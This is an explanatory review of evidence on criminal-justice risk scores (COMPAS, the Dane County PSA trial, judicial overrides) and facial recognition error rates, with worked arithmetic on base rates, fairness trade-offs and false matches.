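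Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, to calculate how often a "high risk" label for violence is correct. The label caught 39.6% of the people who were later arrested for violence and wrongly flagged 9.2% of everyone else. If those rates applied to 1,000 released defendants, 30 of whom would later be arrested for violence, the label would catch 12 of the 30 and also flag 89 of the other 970. Only 12 of the 101 flags, or about 12%, would be correct. The figure was 47% in the Florida data because the study counted violence more broadly and 17.3% of defendants met the definition. Rescaling the scores to give accurate percentages would not fix this, because the same people would still rank highest.

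In response to such criticism, Desmarais and colleagues argue that pretrial tools predict violence much better than chance. That is compatible with Pollanen's arithmetic, because a flagged defendant in the example is about four times as likely as the average one to be arrested for violence. By the threshold rule, a 12% risk justifies jail only if releasing someone who then commits a violent crime is more than seven times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. But the label "high risk" probably suggests a chance well above one in eight, and Pollanen wants courts to print the actual odds beside it.

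### Missing and misleading outcomes

Almost all these figures come from defendants whom judges released, which can distort them, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose two men have identical files, but one threatens a witness in the corridor and the judge jails him. Only the other man's behaviour enters the data. If judges often jail the more dangerous of two similar defendants, people with such files will look safer in the records than they are. This distortion is likely to be greatest at high scores, if judges release fewer of those defendants.

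Some studies fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. This assumption holds only if judges learn nothing useful from information missing from the file. Pollanen accepts that the true rate of violence may be higher than the recorded one but doubts that the difference matters much. If the rate in the example were 6% instead of 3%, the share of flags that are correct would rise from about 12% to about 22%.

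Past decisions can also change the outcomes that do get recorded. A child may be safe because a caseworker visited, so a model trained on the records may wrongly learn that similar children need no visit. Language models now write some of the code for risk models, and they often fail to account for this. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on such coding tasks. Without hints, the first six models tested never handled the problem correctly in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. When the instructions spelled out what to estimate and how, the success rate was 99% to 100%. Some answers mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct for it in the code.

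Even for released defendants, an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. Victims don't report many offences, police don't solve many others, and they sometimes arrest the wrong person. If 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, but police catch half of them in one and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates will be 15% and 7.5%. A score that predicts arrests accurately will rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they commit crimes at the same rate. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin recommend also checking scores against convictions, filed charges or people's own reports of what they did.

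Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, because a missed court date depends less on where police patrol than an arrest does. But these studies may count someone who leaves the state to avoid trial the same as someone who can't get a lift to court.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). These predictions were correct at similar rates, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, but the error rates differed widely. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been rated medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, 28%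 of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been rated low risk.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica was using the wrong measure. A judge at a hearing can't know who will reoffend and has to go by the score, so a given score should mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard, judging by ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59%.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also affects the share of predictions that came true, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

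Both sides could be right about COMPAS, because a calibrated score can still produce unequal error rates, as in Long's caving example. In the example below, the score is either "high" or "low". In both groups, 60% of defendants with a high score and 20% of those with a low score would reoffend, so the score is calibrated for each group. The court detains everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
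|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High score | 500 | 250 |
| Low score | 500 | 750 |
| Would reoffend | 400 (300 high, 100 low) | 300 (150 high, 150 low) |
| Would not reoffend | 600 (200 high, 400 low) | 700 (100 high, 600 low) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400, or 25% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

People in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to go to jail as such people in group B, even though the score estimates risk correctly for both groups. This happens because a larger share of group A has a 60% risk, and 40% of people at that risk will not reoffend.

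The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 14% by releasing 286 of the group's 500 high-scoring defendants at random. It would then miss 68% of the future offenders in group A, compared with 50% in group B. It would also jail people in group B while releasing people in group A who had the same risk.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is general. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and the wrong flags all fall on the 1 − p of people who would not reoffend. So

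FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in two groups, the same share of the people a tool flags as high risk go on to reoffend, and the tool misses the same share of those who reoffend. If reoffending is more common in one group, the tool must also wrongly flag a larger share of the people in that group who don't reoffend, unless every flag is correct or the tool catches no reoffenders at all.

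Someone might suspect that the trouble comes from cutting a detailed score into "high" and "low". Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that it doesn't. They asked for a calibrated score whose average is the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and the same in both groups among people who don't. Call those averages x and y. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate:

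p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If two groups share x and y but have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. The score would have to give every future offender 100% and everyone else zero. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a court has to give up either having the equation hold for both groups or having both groups share x and y.

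The proofs don't settle which standard a court should prefer. They also take the recorded base rates as given, though these may partly reflect policing. Pollanen illustrates the effect of policing with two invented groups that commit violence at the same 3% rate. A harmless person in the more heavily policed group has a 35% chance of having each kind of mark on their record, compared with 15% in the other group. With the same points formula, 64% of flags are correct in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one. The model is much simpler than a real court tool, but it shows that a points formula can treat two equally dangerous groups very differently.

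Not all other tools show the Florida pattern. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues found broadly similar validity across racial groups, except in three comparisons, where it was notably lower for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that the underlying studies mostly checked whether equal scores meant equal risk, and that comparing error rates might have been less reassuring.

### Judges, volunteers and formulas

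A risk score with an AUC of 0.7 may still be worth using if judges make worse decisions without it. This is hard to test because of selective labels: researchers can see how released defendants behave, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around the problem using bail cases in New York City. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80% of a similar group, researchers can start with the defendants the lenient judge released, whose behaviour they know. They can use an algorithm to "jail" the riskiest until 80% of the original group remains free, then compare the result with what happened under the stricter judge. For defendants whom even lenient judges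 jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

In the simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant missing court. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release risky people with minor charges and to be too hard on low-risk people with serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that some of their errors came from inconsistency.

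These gains come from a simulation. No court was using the algorithm, which was more flexible than the tools courts buy. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where they made those mistakes improved results, while replacing every decision had mixed effects, depending on how the errors were weighed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2025 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than judges deciding alone.

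Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with the predictions of people who had no legal training. They recruited 400 people online, who each read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each one would reoffend within two years. The study covered 1,000 defendants, and 20 people judged each one. Their majority vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and a formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well. Individual participants averaged about 62%, so combining their predictions improved accuracy. About 48% of the defendants had reoffended, so predicting that none of them would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

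The volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, an advantage judges usually lack. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original result under the same conditions, then varied the conditions. Without feedback, people did considerably worse, while the statistical tools kept their accuracy. The tools also did better when there was more information to weigh. Scientific American reported that the earlier study's researchers disputed these findings. Still, the version without feedback seems closer to a courtroom, because judges seldom get a prompt and complete record of what released defendants did. Neither experiment included the lawyers, police reports and other distractions of a real hearing.

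### Language models

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo to predict whether the same 1,000 defendants would reoffend. Without training for the task, the models came within two percentage points of COMPAS's accuracy on average, but they did not beat it or the volunteers. They predicted reoffending too often, and unevenly across racial groups. Adding photographs changed the predictions, even though the people pictured were not the defendants. When told to avoid discrimination, a model sometimes predicted that almost no one would reoffend.

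Today's models are far stronger than those three, but even a better model can't recover facts that a seven-line description leaves out, and predictions based on two facts are already about as accurate as those from COMPAS. Models can also be poorly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models could rank cases well in many tasks but still give badly wrong percentages, which would mislead a judge who applied a fixed threshold.

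In a study of sentencing data, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions added nothing to the variables already on file, though those variables predicted little themselves. Results were better in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), which gave language models new material to analyse. The models read messages that people in low-security correctional facilities had written to one another, and these contained information about reoffending that was missing from the standard records. A judge would rarely have anything comparable at a first bail hearing.

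## Do judges decide better when they see a risk score?

A tool can predict better than a judge without improving the judge's decisions. The judge may ignore the tool, follow it mainly when it is wrong, or already agree with it. Researchers can measure a score's effect by giving it to the court in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first of its kind for a risk score in a working court.

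### The Dane County trial

People arrested in Dane County soon appear before a court commissioner, a judicial officer whom the researchers call a judge. The commissioner can grant a signature bond, which costs nothing, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail, while in the other half they received no PSA or recommendation. Commissioners could disagree with the recommendation.

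*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper (2024).

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
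| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases even when they hadn't seen its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The resulting agreement rate of about three in four therefore greatly overstates the PSA's influence. The PSA mostly changed which people had to post cash bail, while the share who had to post it hardly moved, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

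These changes did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. A false positive here means setting cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond, and a false negative means granting a signature bond to someone who is then rearrested. The researchers found no significant change in either error, or in the misclassification rate, which adds the two with equal weight. They also found no significant change when they looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

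### Counting errors that nobody can see

Because of selective labels, the researchers could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They therefore could not count the false positives, but randomisation let them measure how the number changed when judges saw the score.

Imagine 1,000 defendants in each half of a trial. In each half, some number N would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes N roughly equal in the two halves, although nobody knows what it is. Suppose judges grant signature bonds to 600 of these people without the score and to 610 with it. The rest are false positives, N − 600 in one half and N − 610 in the other. The score has therefore prevented ten false positives, whatever the value of N. If TN stands for true negatives, meaning people who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, then

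FP(with score) − FP(without score) = TN(without score) − TN(with score)

False negatives are easier, because the researchers can see who received a signature bond and had a new arrest.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant that he was high risk and this changed how he behaved. The method also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't alter how a judge handles the others. A commissioner who has read hundreds of PSA reports might start to weigh criminal records as the tool does even when no score is shown, which would make the measured effect too small. The researchers limited their analysis to first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County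 data to examine how biases in judges' behaviour can shift a trial's estimates.

### The tool without a judge

The tool never decided a case alone during the trial. But the researchers had its recommendation for every case, so they could estimate limits on how well it would have done on its own.

In the 943 cases where judges did not see the PSA, the judge and the tool made the same errors whenever they agreed, so only their disagreements matter for comparing them. The tool would have required cash from 195 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds. If 25% of them had a new arrest, the same share as in the whole sample, the tool would have avoided 49 false negatives but added 146 false positives.

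The tool would also have spared 89 people whom the judge required to post cash, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, sparing them would remove 89 false positives, but the tool would still make 57 more false positives than the judge. If police would have arrested all 89 again, the tool would make 146 more false positives and 40 more false negatives than the judge. So the tool would make more false positives in either case, but it could make more or fewer false negatives.

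The researchers' own limits, which also draw on the cases where judges saw the PSA, led to the same conclusion. The tool alone produced substantially more false positives than the judges did, with no clear difference in false negatives. Which did better depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the judges clearly did better if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. For violent arrests, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. No ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the tool. Below those thresholds, the data couldn't show which did better, so the trial doesn't settle the question for someone who thinks a missed crime is ten times as bad as needless bail.

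The tool did poorly partly because the county's own matrix recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%. The researchers then used Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's, to decide from the same facts. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges' and produced more false positives.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. Under the best rule of the kind they considered, judges would see the PSA only when it flagged a risk of violence and its other two scores were fairly high. Compared with never showing the PSA, this would have lowered the misclassification rate by about one percentage point.

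### The final results

The trial's full results were reported to the county in January 2024, after a two-year follow-up. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the PSA shifted commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people at level 5 of 6 for risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% received signature bonds when commissioners saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, at 30% with the PSA and 19% without it.

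But the PSA did not reduce crime or jail time. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations, though they are certain of neither. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those who scored low.

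The other explanation is that bail itself did little. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. The other 95% would behave the same either way. If that is right, many of the "correct" decisions in the earlier analysis achieved nothing. For example, if a judge required cash bail and the defendant paid it and then committed a crime, the decision counted as correct because the judge had identified a future offender.

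In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose dividing defendants into four groups by how cash bail would affect them: those who would avoid a new arrest with or without it, those who would avoid one only with it, those who would be arrested again either way, and those who would be arrested again only if it were imposed. An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens if the judge does not intervene, so it can give the same high number to someone whom bail would keep from a new arrest and someone whom it wouldn't.

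The data come from a second trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from files, without a hearing. The judges granted release without cash bail in 18.3% of cases without the PSA and 23.6% with it. Their agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to about 48%, a shift similar in size to Dane County's. But in Utah the shift meant noticeably more releases, because the tool's recommendations were more lenient than the judges' usual decisions.

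Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, without waiting for the results of its randomized trial (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Commissioners still don't have to follow the PSA, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

### Judges who override

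A study of another court seems to support the opposite view. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received a tool's recommendations to release or detain defendants. They examined whether the judges' overrides led to more or less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

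A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both predict equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they compared lenient and strict judges who had received similar cases. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 10% of those released commit misconduct when judges release 80%, and 11% do when judges release 90%. Extending the trend suggests a rate of 12% if a judge released them all. This estimate assumes the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge,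 but the researchers got similar results from several other methods, including one that relied less on this assumption.

On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool. When judges overrode the tool, 90% did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

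The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for apparently similar defendants. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used facts that the tool lacked. Worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been accused of a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race.

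Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people. A group that small is enough to suggest that some judges can improve on a tool, but any description of those judges is tentative.

### How both findings can be true

The Dane County researchers found that a tool on its own did worse than judges, but Angelova and colleagues found that one would do better than most judges. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

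| | Dane County trial | Angelova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Judges with the score and judges without it | Judges who saw the recommendation and the tool alone |
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or detention |
| Main outcome | New arrest, with missed court and violent arrest measured separately | Any missed court date or new arrest |
| Tool's threshold | The county's rule, which was harsher than the judges | Adjusted to match each judge's release rate |

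The threshold probably matters most. In Dane County, the PSA required cash from about 36% of people and the judges from about 25%, so the PSA's higher number of false positives is unsurprising. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by making the tool they studied exactly as lenient as each judge. Their result therefore compares how well the tool and the judges rank defendants, while the Dane County comparison also reflects the county's choice of threshold. Dane County's judges might still have beaten the PSA at an equal rate of cash bail, since the PSA seems to have ranked people poorly there.

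The main comparisons also address different questions. Angelova and colleagues had no group of judges who worked without the tool, so they could not measure how its recommendations affected judges' decisions. Seeing a recommendation might improve a judge's decisions but still leave them worse than the tool's. It might also make no difference on average because it helps some judges and misleads others.

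### Recommendations and blame

The PSA reports in Dane County contained both scores and a recommendation, so the trial can't show which of them changed decisions. Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two using a 2011 Kentucky law. Judges there already received defendants' risk levels, and the law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. High-risk defendants received no such recommendation. Albright looked at defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, whose scores were almost the same.

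For these borderline cases, the lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since it didn't give them a better prediction. Newspapers and voters can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone notices when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share responsibility for a release that goes wrong.

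The threshold formula shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a judge fears a bad release four times as much as a needless detention. Her threshold for detention is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a recommendation makes her fear a bad release half as much, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. She now releases a defendant with a 25% risk, although her estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

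Albright's evidence fits this explanation but doesn't show what the judges were thinking. Some may have treated a recommendation backed by law as an instruction. A recommendation could also expose a judge to more blame than having none, if the tool recommends detention and the judge releases the person anyway.

### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Texas

Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them keep low-risk people convicted of felonies out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

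One reason was that the tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, while judges often treated youth as a reason for mercy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marital status and employment also predicted more lenient departures from the tool's advice, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the advice implied. In a simulation they describe, where judges always followed the tool's recommendations to divert people from prison, sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. That trade-off might have suited Virginia's lawmakers, who mainly wanted to imprison fewer low-risk people. The simulation assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so its results are less certain than those about what judges did.

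The effect on release was clearer in Travis County, Texas. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (CarlyWill Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers, 2025) compared people booked into jail just before and just after the county adopted a risk score. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money bail, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Poor defendants seemed to account for most of the difference. The researchers found no increase in violent reoffending before trial, but some signs of a small increase in non-violent reoffending.

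This method works well if nothing else changed when the score was introduced. It also measures the effect of the whole policy, including any new expectations about whom judges should release, rather than the effect of the score's information alone. Still, the results from Travis County and Utah suggest that a score can increase releases where judges usually require money bail from people the tool rates as low risk. Dane County's judges already granted signature bonds to three-quarters of defendants, so releases could not increase as much there.

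### Experiments with online volunteers

Researchers can control conditions much more tightly in an online experiment than in a court. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour, and showed some of them a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score raised their predictions of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

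A score can also affect a decision without changing the decision-maker's prediction of risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 people. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to approve government home improvement loans. The researchers estimated how likely participants were to detain someone, or refuse a loan, at each level of perceived risk.

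Participants who saw a risk score for defendants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, seeing a score made people more cautious at a given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the threshold formula, a score can change the weights as well as the probability. A tool that improves predictions might therefore make decisions worse if the government wants officials to care about more than risk.

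Such experiments can show that a score caused a change, because researchers choose at random who sees it and keep everything else the same, but not how large the change would be in court. Volunteers have no legal training, never meet the defendant, and face no criticism from voters or newspapers if a release goes wrong. A judge may also have seen the same tool's scores hundreds of times and learned where it fails, or learned to ignore it. Even volunteers don't always respond much. In another experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

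### Good reasons to override

The usual defence of overrides is that judges have information the tool lacks. A record may show a missed court date but not that the defendant was in hospital. Angelova and colleagues found some support for this by training a model to imitate each group of judges using only facts available to both the judges and the tool. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests that they used other facts well, but the worse judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they took into account seems to have added mistakes.

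Judges may also have aims besides predicting misconduct, so an override that looks like an error could be a reasonable choice. A judge in Virginia who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may accept that he is likely to reoffend but consider him less to blame than an older man. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by overlooking these competing aims. This defence is weaker for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also got similar results when they weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society.

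An override isn't fair just because the judge had an aim other than reducing risk. Judges have long shown mercy to young people when sentencing, but no legitimate aim explains giving someone a longer sentence because he is Black. To tell good overrides from bad ones, a court would need to know why judges made them as well as what happened afterwards.

### At most modest effects

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They put most weight on the Dane County trial. Before-and-after studies are more favourable. One meta-analysis of 22 studies found that after courts and agencies adopted risk tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers who combined them rated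 the evidence as weak. Agencies that adopt a risk tool often already want to lock up fewer people, so incarceration might have fallen without the tool.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see little sign that judges rely too much on the tools, since judges override them often and, in Virginia, followed them less over time. This eases the general concern about automation bias, but it doesn't show that judges override the tools in the right cases. A judge could reject sound advice in one case and accept bad advice in another. Small average effects can also hide large effects on some defendants, such as those near Kentucky's boundary between moderate and high risk.

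The review does not settle whether better technology would do more, because the strongest studies cover only a few tools, almost all of them American and based on old statistical methods. A more accurate model might help judges choose whom to release. But Griffin and colleagues estimated that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people in Dane County. If that is right, better predictions about who should pay it could not prevent many crimes or missed court dates there.

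## How often does facial recognition pick the wrong person?

Facial recognition software that is very rarely wrong on a single comparison can still often pick the wrong person, because one search may involve millions of comparisons. The risk also depends on how clear the photograph is, where the police set the threshold for a match, and whether the person they want is in the database.

### From photograph to candidate list

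The software first finds a face in the picture and locates features such as the eyes to straighten and crop the image. A neural network then converts the face into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train the network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The trained network can then compare the faces of people who were not in the training data.

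One common measure of how similar two vectors a and b are is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results, while |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Companies often convert the result to their own scale.

Passport gates and phones use verification, comparing one face with one stored photograph to check that people are who they claim to be. Police mostly use identification, which compares one face with many to find out whose it is. In a search of stored photographs, only faces that score above the threshold reach the candidate list. If the police set no threshold, the list always contains somebody. With live cameras, a score above the threshold raises an alert.

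### Ten million comparisons

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. An impostor at a passport gate would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. But a search of ten million photographs would produce about ten false matches. For a false match rate f and a gallery of N photographs,

expected false matches = N × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^N

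If software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of photographs of different people, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% when it searches 100,000 photographs, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. These figures treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true because some people have many lookalikes. If a live camera scans 20,000 people in a day and the same software checks each against a watchlist of 18,000, it makes 360 million comparisons and would raise about 360 false alerts. A live system therefore needs a far lower false match rate than a passport gate does to be usable.

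### What a "93% match" means

If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is a false match, however high the scores. Police usually don't know whether he is. Suppose a search finds the culprit 99% of the time when he is in the database, and returns somebody else 33% of the time when he isn't. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such searches.

| Culprits in the database | Searches that find the culprit | Searches that return only other people | Share of results that include the culprit |
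|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 792 | 66 | 92% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 198 | 264 | 43% |

The software and the threshold are the same in both rows, but a result is much less trustworthy in the second. So a "93% match", which is usually a score of 0.93 on the company's scale, does not mean a 93% probability that the police have the right person. Some scores could not be mistaken for probabilities, such as those from one algorithm that British police plan to use, which go up to 18,922.

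### The American benchmark

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, runs the best-known tests of facial recognition. It measures how often an algorithm ranks the right person first, which suits detectives who will look through a list, and how often it errs when only matches above a set similarity score count. The best algorithms are now extremely accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists puts their error rate in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites accuracy figures as high as 99.95%.

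In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA, which makes the algorithm that British police plan to use, came first in every NIST test on police mugshots, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. According to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), it also came first with visa and border photographs, making over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry, and ranked in the top tier for fairness in false positives. These rankings compare the algorithm with its competitors, but don't measure how often it would err on a blurred image from a shop camera.

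NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken with an attendant present. Canmetin and colleagues note that NIST has since added webcam images, which make up 14% of the dataset, but that these are still much clearer than most street footage, where people wear sunglasses, turn away or walk through shadow. Some police searches also use galleries far larger than 12 million.

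Accuracy also varies between groups of people. For a study published in 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. That is a good reason to buy one of those algorithms, but it is little evidence of how software that a police force bought years ago performs.

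### The British database test

Britain's national database of custody photographs used facial recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the version then in use, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). Its gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

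With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The trouble came when the person was not in the gallery:

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the gallery | False match, if not in the gallery: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
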